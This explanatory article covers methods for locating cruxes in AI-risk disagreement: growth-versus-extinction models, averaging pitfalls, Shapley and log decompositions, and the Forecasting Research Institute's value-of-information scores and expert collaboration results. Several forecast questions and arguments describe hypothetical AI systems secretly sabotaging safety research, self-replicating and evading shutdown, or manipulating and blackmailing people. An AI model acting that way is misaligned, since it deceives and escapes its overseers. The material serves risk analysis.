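The answer depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. With γ at 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption is worth the same, and a tenfold rise adds ln 10, or 2.3. The break-even risk is 1 − 6/8.3, about 28%. With γ at 2, a tenfold rise adds only 0.9, and the break-even risk is 1 − 6/6.9, about 13%. Even unlimited consumption adds no more than 1, so a person with this γ should never accept a risk above 1/7, about 14%, just to become richer.

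Jones asks how long a society should go on using such a technology. In the model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction, and consumption stays constant once the society stops. Another year is worth the risk as long as the gain from 10% more consumption exceeds 1% of the value of being alive. With log utility, the condition is `0.10 > 0.01 × (6 + 0.1 × years)`, which holds for 40 years. By then, consumption has grown 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. With γ at 2, the society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of about 4%.

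The next table returns to the simple gamble and shows how a critic's edits move the break-even risk.

| Edit | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 28% | 13% |
| consumption rises 100-fold | 43% | 14% |
| a year of life is worth 10 | 19% | 8% |
| AI also doubles the years people have left | 64% | 57% |
| the same growth would arrive safely one generation later, and ten generations count | 2.8% | 1.3% |

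The last two edits, which change the structure rather than a value, matter far more than the first two. Doubling people's remaining years doubles the value of the AI future, which no plausible rise in consumption can do when γ is 2. The last edit compares taking the gamble now with waiting. Waiting deprives one generation of its extra consumption, while extinction would deprive all ten of everything, so the acceptable risk falls to a tenth of its original value. Carlsmith's 5% is below every figure in the first row and above both figures in the last. Two people who accept his estimate and agree about γ could still reach opposite conclusions, because one of them thinks people could get the benefits of AI later.

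### When inputs move together

Both tools sample each range independently unless the model's author links them, which can badly distort the average. In the researcher model, the size of the risk and the share that more research would remove are probably related, because the harder alignment is, the higher the risk and the less each researcher achieves. The table changes only this relationship and keeps all three ranges the same.

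| Risk and share removed | Mean reduction per researcher |
|---|---|
| move in exactly opposite directions | 1.8 in a million |
| are unrelated | 3.7 in a million |
| rise and fall together | 7.8 in a million |

The median is 1.5 in a million in all three cases, so someone who looks only at the median won't notice the problem. The truth is probably somewhere between the first two rows, and in that case the default setting overstates the average by up to a factor of two. With Carlsmith's reviewers, the error went the other way, and treating their answers as unrelated halved the average risk.

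A critic can fix this by adding a cell or variable for the difficulty of alignment and calculating both inputs from it. But the critic first has to notice that the link is missing, which is harder than noticing a wrong number that is visible on the page.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

A lopsided result has a mean far from its median. According to the Squiggle Hub announcement, Squiggle handles ranges such as "5 to 5M" better than Guesstimate does. If that range is lognormal, its median is 5,000 and its mean is about 34 million, nearly seven times the top of the range. A few enormous values produce almost all of the mean, and a simulation with 1,000 draws will usually miss them.

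A 2022 dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum concerned the same difference. The Future Fund had offered prizes for essays that changed its probabilities of a catastrophe from loss of control of AI, which were about 3% before 2043 and about 9% before 2100. One entry, Froolow's "Dissolving AI Risk", used a survey of the forum's community to build many synthetic forecasts of the steps to catastrophe. In these forecasts, there was a 33.2% chance that we live in a world where the risk is below 1%, and a 7.6% chance that we live in one where it is above 35%. Froolow summarised the whole distribution as a 1.6% risk.

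That figure was the geometric mean of the odds, which averages forecasts on the log-odds scale that the Analytica model uses. The ordinary mean of the same forecasts was 9.65%, close to the Fund's figure for 2100.

An employee of the FTX Foundation, who had no part in judging the prizes, objected that 1.6% was not a fair betting probability. Suppose your chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The ordinary mean is 25%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If the bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, it earns $5 on average, but someone who relies on the 9% will turn it down. The critic also linked to a short Squiggle program to show that the gap between the two averages grows as more uncertain factors are multiplied.

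Froolow replied that both averages were only snapshots of the distribution, and that acting on a mean can be as silly as buying trousers with 1.97 legs because that is the average number of legs. Froolow argued that the distribution itself mattered more and should change which projects a funder supports. The critic answered that this depends on what the funder can influence. A 10% risk could consist of a 10% chance that the world is almost certainly doomed and a 90% chance that it is almost certainly safe. Safety work would then be worth a great deal if it could change which world we are in, but would achieve little in either world if nothing could change that.

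The critic was right about the probability, and this follows from Froolow's own figures. A 7.6% chance of a risk above 35% contributes at least 2.7 percentage points, so the total cannot be 1.6%. The geometric mean is easier to justify for pooling several experts' opinions into one estimate, and the critic accepted it for that purpose.

Both said that whether the Fund should change its number depended on which average to use, and neither gave way. They had identified the exact source of their disagreement, a statistical question that could have come up with any other risk.

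### Should ignorance be a probability?

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objects to the practice behind all these models, which is to express ignorance as a probability. Imagine a die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Three different questions about the next roll have three different answers:

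- How likely is a star? One in three, judging by the sides you have seen.
- How sure can you be, on the evidence, that a star will come up? One in six, because you know of only one. Lohn calls this Belief.
- How far does the evidence leave a star possible? Four in six, because only two sides are certainly blank. He calls this Plausibility.

For AI risk, he suggests describing a person's view with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 25% might mean (0.25, 0.75, 0), claiming complete knowledge of the odds, or (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), keeping the same one-to-three ratio but claiming to know almost nothing. The Plausibility of extinction is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

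When critics enter ranges in Guesstimate or Squiggle, the result still depends on how many steps somebody else split the argument into. Someone with no idea whether a premise is true might enter a flat range from 0% to 100%, which has a mean of 50%. If they do this for all six of Carlsmith's premises, the mean risk is 1.6%. If they do it for the three-premise version of the same argument, the mean risk is 12.5%.

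The obvious reply is that people who have to act need one number, as the critic of "Dissolving AI Risk" had argued four years earlier. In the second set of figures, Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. Every break-even risk in the table based on Jones's model lies between them, so a government can't use them to decide whether to go ahead. Going ahead and waiting both have consequences, and choosing either means treating the risk as if it were above or below the threshold.

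This reply answers only part of the objection. Lohn would keep probabilities, but he wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. The answers help them decide whether to wait. If the 25% is based on almost no evidence, new evidence could change it a lot, so it may be worth gathering more before doing anything irreversible. Waiting for more evidence is pointless if the 25% is based on complete knowledge of the odds.

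He also suspects that some disagreement about AI risk comes from people answering different questions. With the die, one person could say 17% and another 67% while agreeing about every side they had seen. In a Squiggle file, their answers would look like a disagreement about a number.

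## How can a shared model show which assumption divides two people?

Once two people have entered numbers for the same inputs, they can work out how much each input contributes to the gap between their results. For example, if Anna and Ben both estimate the risk of an AI takeover by multiplying the probabilities of three steps, they can calculate how much of their disagreement comes from each step.

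| Step | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds an AI that could take over | 80% | 50% |
| It seeks power against its makers' wishes | 50% | 5% |
| Nobody stops it | 50% | 8% |
| Result | 20% | 0.2% |

### Swapping one input at a time

Swapping one person's number for the other's, and leaving the rest alone, gives a different answer depending on whose numbers the test starts from. With Ben's 5% for power-seeking, Anna's result falls from 20% to 2%, which closes 18 of the 19.8 percentage points between them. With Anna's 50%, Ben's result rises from 0.2% to 2%, which closes only 1.8 points. The same disagreement therefore accounts for either 91% or 9% of the gap. The separate swaps also don't add up to the gap, since all three together close 42 points starting from Anna's numbers, more than twice the gap, and 3 points starting from Ben's.

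Logarithms remove the ambiguity, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. Anna's figures for building the AI, power-seeking and failure to stop it are 1.6, 10 and 6.25 times Ben's, and these factors multiply to 100, the ratio between their results. On a logarithmic scale, the three assumptions account for about 10%, 50% and 40% of the gap, respectively, whichever person's figures one starts with.

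The same calculation works for Carlsmith's reviewers. The product of Kokotajlo's six probabilities is about 108 times Garfinkel's. The difficulty of alignment accounts for 34% of that gap, the permanent loss of power for 25% and feasibility for 20%, so it is hard to call any one of them the crux.

Dividing the gap between two people's totals among their assumptions doesn't help when the totals match. Wallace and Anonymous 1 both ended at about 2% despite giving opposite answers on feasibility. If Wallace adopted Anonymous 1's 90% for that premise and kept his other figures, his total would rise to 15%, so settling that one disagreement would move their totals apart.

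### Models that are not simple products

Logarithms give a clean answer only when the model multiplies its inputs. Consider a model in which the risk depends on how fast takeoff is:

`risk = chance of fast takeoff × risk if fast + chance of slow takeoff × risk if slow`

The table compares a worried user, whose result is 46%, with a sceptic, whose result is 1.9%.

| Input | Worried | Sceptic | Points closed if the worried user takes the sceptic's value | Points closed if the sceptic takes the worried user's value | Average over all orders |
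|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that takeoff is fast | 90% | 10% | 32 | 7.2 | 19.6 |
| Risk if fast | 50% | 10% | 36 | 4 | 20 |
| Risk if slow | 10% | 1% | 0.9 | 8.1 | 4.5 |

Here the order of importance reverses. The risk in a slow takeoff matters more than anything else to the sceptic, who is almost sure the takeoff will be slow, and hardly matters to the worried user, who thinks that unlikely.

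The last column replaces one person's inputs with the other's, one at a time, in all six possible orders, and averages how much each input moved the result. Economists call this average the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide what a group earns together. It works for any model, and the parts always add up to the whole gap, here 44.1 points. But it is a compromise between two starting points, and the two single-swap columns are more useful for seeing what would persuade the other person.

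The averaging can also take a lot of computing. Two people who differ on five inputs need 32 runs of the model. If they differed on all 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model, they would need 8.6 billion runs, which would take more than 270 years at one second per run. Averaging over a random sample of a hundred orders would take about an hour and give a reasonable estimate.

### How much would an answer move each person?

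Anna and Ben differ mostly about power-seeking, but they may have to wait decades to find out who is right. It would help to have a question that events will answer soon and whose answer would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the Forecasting Research Institute's way of scoring such questions.

The first score is the value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects an answer to move them. The institute builds it from a standard measure of the distance between an old estimate q and a new estimate p, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

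`KL(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))`

A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. KL is how much that score should improve, on average, when the forecaster moves from q to p, if p is right. With U as the catastrophe and C as the event in the question, the formula is

`VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))`

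The institute chose logarithms because it thinks a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a change from 15% to 18%. Its published examples use base 10.

Suppose Anna and Ben ask whether an AI system will secretly sabotage its developer's safety research by 2030. All the figures are invented.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 50% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe if it happens | 30% | 5% |
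| Risk of catastrophe if it doesn't | 10% | 0.1% |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 20% | 0.2% |
| Value of information | 0.0141 | 0.0011 |
| Share of the maximum | 6.5% | 18% |

Anna expects to learn about 13 times as much as Ben, but he has much less uncertainty to remove. The institute therefore also divides each person's score by its maximum, which is the score for learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as the fraction of a person's uncertainty that the answer would remove. By that measure, the question is more informative for Ben.

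Statisticians usually use "value of information" differently, to mean the benefit of knowing more before making a choice. Jackson (2024) explains in *voi for Value of Information calculation* that the term comes from decision theory. In the version of Jones's gamble with a break-even risk of 13%, Anna would refuse if she put the risk at 20% but accept if she learned that the sabotage never happened and her estimate fell to 10%, so the answer could change her choice. Ben would accept whether he put the risk at 0.1% or 5%, so the answer has no value for him in this sense, though it would remove nearly a fifth of his uncertainty.

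### Why nobody can expect their own estimate to drift

Anna's present estimate has to equal the average of her two possible future ones, weighted by how likely she thinks each is:

`P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)`

On average, Anna expects to end up at 50% × 30% + 50% × 10% = 20%. If she expected 25% instead, she would already have a reason to say 25%.

Someone can still be fairly sure which way their estimate will move. Ben is 98% sure that his will fall, but only by 0.1 points, and the 2% chance that it will rise by 4.8 points balances this.

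The rule lets the institute ask for three of the four numbers and calculate the last. It also exposes contradictions. For example, someone might give the catastrophe a 1% chance, the event a 10% chance, and the catastrophe a 20% chance if the event happens, but the last two answers imply that the catastrophe has at least a 2% chance. Forecasters in the institute's study gave 647 sets of answers, and the institute dropped 13 because they were contradictory or implied that the catastrophe was certain or impossible.

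The rule also limits how far a sceptic can expect any question to move their estimate. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to that estimate ever reaching 1%, however well the question is chosen.

People can, however, expect each other's estimates to change. Anna thinks the sabotage is as likely as not, so she expects Ben's estimate to rise from 0.2% to about 2.6% on average. Ben thinks it very unlikely, so he expects Anna's to fall from 20% to about 10%. The institute also calculated these expected changes, using one group's probability for the event and the other group's reactions to it, and suggests that a large difference is an opportunity to bet.

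### How much would an answer narrow the gap?

The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how far two people expect an answer to bring them together. The institute first measures their present disagreement, by adding what Anna would gain in log score by switching to Ben's estimate if he is right to what Ben would gain by switching to hers if she is. For estimates a and b, this simplifies to

`D = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b)`

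It then subtracts the disagreement that will remain once the answer is in:

`VOD = D now − [w × D if C + (1 − w) × D if not C]`

The weight w is a compromise between Anna's and Ben's probabilities for the event, found by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Anna's odds are 1 to 1 and Ben's are 1 to 49, so the compromise is 1 to 7, or a probability of 12.5%.

Their disagreement is now 0.415. It would fall to 0.228 if the sabotage happened and 0.202 if it didn't, for an expected value of 0.205. The VOD is therefore 0.21, about half of the present disagreement. Invented questions like this one do better than real ones. One of the best real questions in the institute's study would have closed only about 5% of the disagreement.

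Sabotage would widen the gap in percentage points, from 19.8 to 25. The institute's measure counts the gap as narrower because Anna's estimate would be six times Ben's instead of a hundred times. Whether the difference or the ratio matters more depends on what they are trying to decide.

A question can have a high VOD even if one of the two people would learn nothing from it. In the institute's example, one person is 99% sure that AGI is coming and the other gives it a 1% chance, but both put the risk of doom at 60% if it comes. The first person also puts the risk at 60% if it doesn't, so the answer has no value of information for that person. The second person's estimate of the risk would rise from 1% to 60% if AGI arrived, and the two would agree completely. If it didn't arrive, they would end up slightly further apart than before. Overall, the question removes about 40% of the disagreement.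 VOD can also be negative, when people expect the answer to push them apart.

### Where the methods fail

This arithmetic assumes that both people are answering the same question. The institute's example is whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system holding out against a powerful government, while a sceptic pictures a minor incident that technically counts. They would then react differently to a "yes" even if they would react identically to any particular event. Better wording helps, but Rosenberg and colleagues accept that it cannot remove the problem.

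Conditional questions add a second ambiguity. Suppose forecasters are asked how risky AI would be if the United States passed a set of safety rules. The rules might lower the risk, but their passing might also be a sign that something alarming had happened first. A forecaster could therefore raise their estimate without thinking the rules are harmful. The institute thinks most of its forecasters counted what an event would signal as well as its effects, so it could not tell whether they thought the event itself would be good or bad.

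Another problem arises when one belief affects several inputs. Anna might give high figures for both power-seeking and failure to stop it because she thinks AI will improve too fast for anyone to test it properly. The logarithms would then show two disagreements, accounting for 50% and 40% of the gap, when a single disagreement about takeoff speed accounts for 90%. Soares's review of Carlsmith had this pattern. As with unlinked inputs in Squiggle, the arithmetic doesn't show that anything is missing.

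Adding up the scores of several questions about the future doesn't work either. Two questions that each remove 5% of Anna's uncertainty might together remove 10%, barely more than 5% if they track the same thing, or more than 10% if only the combination of answers is alarming. McCaslin and colleagues asked forecasters about combinations of answers to four questions, which is laborious because four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations.

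The hardest failure to notice is a disagreement that lies outside the model, because the shares always add up to 100% of the gap between the two results, whether or not the two people believe those results. Kokotajlo's and Garfinkel's chains differ by a factor of 108, but the overall estimates they gave separately differ by a factor of only about 30, so dividing the gap between their chains explains a larger disagreement than the one they have. A simple check is to ask Anna what she would believe if Ben convinced her about power-seeking. The model gives 2%. If she says 15%, she has reasons that she hasn't entered.

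### Extracting premises from what people have said

These methods need two people who are willing to fill in the same form, and most participants in the public argument about AI never will. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to recover the premises from talk instead. They used language models to analyse 491 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, which features long interviews with AI researchers, executives and critics. The procedure has four steps:

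1. Language models summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects.
2. Two models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, separately list each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. A third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compares the lists and writes the final version. Each premise gets a type: a definition, a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, or a value.
3. The models pair every optimistic argument on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different guest. They check whether the conclusions contradict each other and, if so, list the premises that clash.
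4. For each clash, they judge whether it would disappear if the two people settled one of the others. If it wouldn't, it is a "root".

The last step is a swap test that uses a model's judgment instead of arithmetic. The procedure found three root disagreements between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks fears of AI catastrophe are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee control of superintelligent AI. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, whether many good AI systems could make a disaster recoverable, and whether the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures to new technology applies to disasters that allow no second chance. Four other disagreements followed from the one about gradual improvement.

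On existential risk, the method compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, and about 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. Claims about causes made up 40% of the roots and forecasts 26%, both well above their share of all the premises. Facts made up 19%, half their share of all the premises, and values 11%. On jobs, forecasts made up nearly half of the roots. On AI companions, only a quarter of the opposing pairs actually contradicted each other. Those clashes concerned values and definitions more often than in the other two debates, though the sample was too small to be sure.

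This helps in choosing what to do next. Waiting can show whether a forecast was right, and research can test a claim about causes, but neither will settle what counts as real companionship. It also fits the institute's conclusion that its two groups did not differ mainly over values. However, people who agree to discuss AI for two hours with a technically trained host may favour technical arguments, and Koçak and colleagues point out that the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that formed their opinion.

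The published checks by people cover only part of the method. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 arguments extracted from 30 of the summaries and accepted 196 without reservation. This was better than for an earlier version, when one or both had reservations about 11 of 109. But the students compared the arguments with summaries written by language models, and no published check by people covers how the method identifies the crux by deciding which clashes are roots.

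The method also produces no probabilities, so it cannot show how much each root contributes. It may report a contradiction where there is none. For example, LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Someone who put the risk at 2% could agree with both.

Adding probabilities would turn such an argument into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked questions in which each question has a probability for every combination of answers to the questions it depends on. The podcast method supplies the questions and links, but estimating the probabilities is laborious. A typical argument in the study had five premises, and if each is either true or false, the conclusion alone could need 32 probabilities.

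McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people to build simplified networks that leave out most of the combinations. In an interview of about an hour, each person estimated the overall risk, then named an event, at least 10% likely by a certain date, that would change their estimate a lot. Assuming that event had happened, they named a second for a later date, and then a third. The researchers turned 24 interviews into 75 precise questions. Eight forecasters, mostly superforecasters, then rated a selection of these against the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions that will resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites. The panel was small, and the process took a lot of work, some of which the researchers think language models could do.

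## Did sceptics and worried experts converge when they forecast the same questions?

The Forecasting Research Institute developed its scores for cruxes after an experiment in persuasion had mostly failed. In 2022 it rewarded experts and superforecasters partly for persuading each other about this century's risks, but their views on AI hardly changed. The institute then invited some firm sceptics back to work with far more worried people, and asked both groups to find the questions that divided them.

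### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to predict accurately and to write reasons that made others' predictions more accurate.

The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a wider category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological risks, but the gap was much larger for AI. Neither group persuaded the other much, though Rosenberg and colleagues note that the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

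Critics blamed the setup. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly met the arguments for AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had been unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped, because he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought the opposite. If these critics were right, better-chosen people with more time would agree more, which could be tested.

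### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute ran the follow-up, an adversarial collaboration, in April and May 2023. It released its report in March 2024, and a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and given good reasons. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and the institute expected them to put the risk of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended the first candidates, and the institute then searched more widely.

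Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, on a narrower definition than Carlsmith's. Only two things counted:

- human extinction
- a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million

An AI that permanently took power but left billions of people alive and reasonably prosperous would not count, although Carlsmith would very probably count it.

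The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Most of them also joined three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Everyone debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

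Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into precise questions, and each person spent about ten minutes on each. It also asked for about an hour's work on each of four. It then scored the answers on the two measures described above, how much a question would change each person's view and how much closer it would bring opponents.

### How far the estimates moved

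| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. On the institute's logarithmic measure of disagreement, it shrank by about 27%. Almost all of the narrowing came from the concerned group, where six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised one. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, so their median rose slightly while their mean fell.

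The reasons people gave make this look even less like persuasion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI after GPT-4's release. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover that does not kill everyone, and one gave no reason. The sixth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, which is the only stated reason that looks like the effect of evidence in the debate.

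The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median concerned participant gave 32%. Their dispute is therefore not just about whether a few people would survive somewhere remote.

The institute considered four explanations for a disagreement this stubborn:

1. The two sides had not engaged enough, or did not understand each other.
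2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
3. They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
4. They disagreed about something broader than AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

### Did they understand each other?

At the end, each participant listed the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group's account of the sceptical case closely matched the sceptics' own. The sceptical arguments were that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical, and that people have controlled other dangerous technologies.

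The sceptics also described the case for concern well, but a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's forum summary noticed an omission. The concerned participants began their own list with the claim that *survival* requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The sceptics left this out, although it directly answers their favourite argument and is the same objection that Soares made to Carlsmith's chain of premises. Their version of the case instead put much more emphasis than the concerned participants did on the argument that people should be cautious about a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely. Some sceptics may have mistaken a claim that the outcome was probable for a plea for caution.

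Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the other group, and one was dissatisfied. In the concerned group, six were satisfied and three dissatisfied. Some people on each side still thought the other misunderstood them or had its facts wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against this explanation "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. The project does show that more time and better-chosen experts, which the tournament's critics had hoped would produce convergence, were not enough.

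### Would events by 2030 settle it?

The table lists some of the most informative questions for each side, and one that people often discuss but that turned out to be useless. The last two columns show how much the answer would reduce a typical member's uncertainty about the catastrophe.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, sceptics | Chance, concerned | Uncertainty removed, sceptics | Uncertainty removed, concerned |
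|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% | 30% | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 40% | 0.45% | 0% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 0% | 2.43% |
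| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 0% | 2.04% |
| Experts whom the concerned group picks agree that a solution to alignment exists in principle | 5% | 5% | 0.01% | 1.51% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 10% | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Each side would learn most from hearing that people it already trusts had changed their minds. This is probably because a superforecaster who sees another superforecaster change their mind suspects that good evidence has turned up, rather than because participants would simply follow their peers. The other camp does not draw that conclusion, and seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their estimates at all.

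The institute concluded that the two groups' top cruxes did not overlap, apart from this shared interest in their own peers. That conclusion depends on the ranking method. The institute ranked questions by the absolute amount of information they provided, which is tiny for anyone who starts near 0.1%. Ranked by the share of uncertainty removed, as in the table, the question about METR (then called ARC Evals) comes second for the sceptics and is also among the best for the concerned group. The question was whether METR's tests would show all three abilities in real conditions or a close simulation.

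The METR question was also the best at narrowing disagreement. In 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, some version of it closed more of the gap than any other question. One typical pair, whom the institute calls Blake and Yael, shows how this works.

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
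| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A compromise between Blake's and Yael's forecasts gives METR a 22% chance of finding the abilities. Weighted by that chance, the expected gap between the two after METR reports is 21.7 points. That is about one point less than the current 22.7, or a 5.35% reduction in their disagreement on the logarithmic measure. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the case where METR doesn't find the abilities and Yael becomes slightly less worried. If METR does find them, the two end up further apart than before.

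Other sceptics would react much more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%. Some of the concerned group would become less worried, because catching dangerous abilities in time would show that the test works. Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments but were willing to respond to a demonstration.

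Some answers would push people apart. Riley, who put the risk at 30%, gave a 20% chance that the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at one in a billion, would keep the same estimate either way. Since the more likely outcome raises Riley's estimate, Riley and Claire can expect to disagree about 10% more in 2030 than they did in 2023.

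The two groups disagreed about economic growth, which the Full Takeoff Model and GATE both calculate. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the median sceptic gave 2%, and the groups' ranges did not overlap. But when the institute asked what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe, ten people said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference, with members of both groups on each side. Some took fast growth as proof that people had learned to control very capable AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was on its way. So two people could agree on every parameter of GATE and the growth curve it produces, and still revise their risk estimates in opposite directions.

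One reason to distrust the crux scores is that participants' answers depended on how long they spent on them. The question about "escalating warning shots" asked whether AI would cause one large disaster and then, within three years, another about ten times as bad. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant said that this would raise the risk to 37%. After an hour, the median answer was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

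People also seem to predict their own reactions badly. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to change their estimates little, but during the same two months, three of them lowered their estimates because policymakers had started to pay attention. The method relies on people knowing what would change their minds, and in the one case the project could check, they apparently did not. But policymakers' attention is not quite the same as the policies in the question, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

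Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that near-term events explain little of the disagreement. They say one possible reason is that they missed the best questions. If each participant could learn the answer to the one question that was best for them, it would remove about 5% of the median concerned participant's uncertainty and nearly 10% of the median sceptic's. The group figures are lower because members of the same group had different best questions.

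### A thousand years

A participant suggested asking about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The institute grouped together extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The two sides' estimates then looked much more alike.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
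| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

Over the whole period, the sceptics therefore gave a 30% chance of disaster and the concerned group 40%. (The sceptics' other three figures add up to almost 40% because each is the median of a separate set of answers.) Both groups also expected "powerful AI", better than humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group.

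The two camps differ on dates, but they may also disagree about the danger itself. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

But the similar totals cover different events. Before 2100, the concerned group gave 12% to an AI deliberately causing extinction and 3% to an AI doing so by accident, while the sceptics gave 0.02% and 0.01%. The sceptics gave a higher probability to a large fall in well-being through human misuse of AI, at 4% against 2%. A sceptic's 30% therefore appears to include much more misery, spread over centuries, and much less extinction than the concerned group's total. Still, the forecasts contradict the common view that sceptics think AI will never amount to much.

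The sceptics had several reasons for expecting a gap of centuries between powerful AI and AI in charge:

- The last few per cent of tasks may need people for a very long time, as with self-driving cars.
- Physical skill may lag far behind mental skill, and power over the world requires the physical kind.
- AI may run out of useful training data.
- People may choose not to use what they have built. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without wide deployment, and the median concerned participant gave 4%.

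The concerned group replied that AI does not need robots, because it can act through computer systems and through people it pays, tricks or blackmails. They also expected human-level AI to speed up its own improvement. The Full Takeoff Model and the AI Futures Model represent this dispute about feedback and takeoff with parameters, but nobody in the collaboration seems to have tried to settle it with a model.

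A second theme was what an advanced AI would want. Sceptics thought that an AI could have a vast range of goals, few of which require killing everyone, and that an indifferent AI would have no reason to do so. Concerned participants thought that most goals would benefit from the resources humans use, so an indifferent AI would still be dangerous.

### Different standards of evidence

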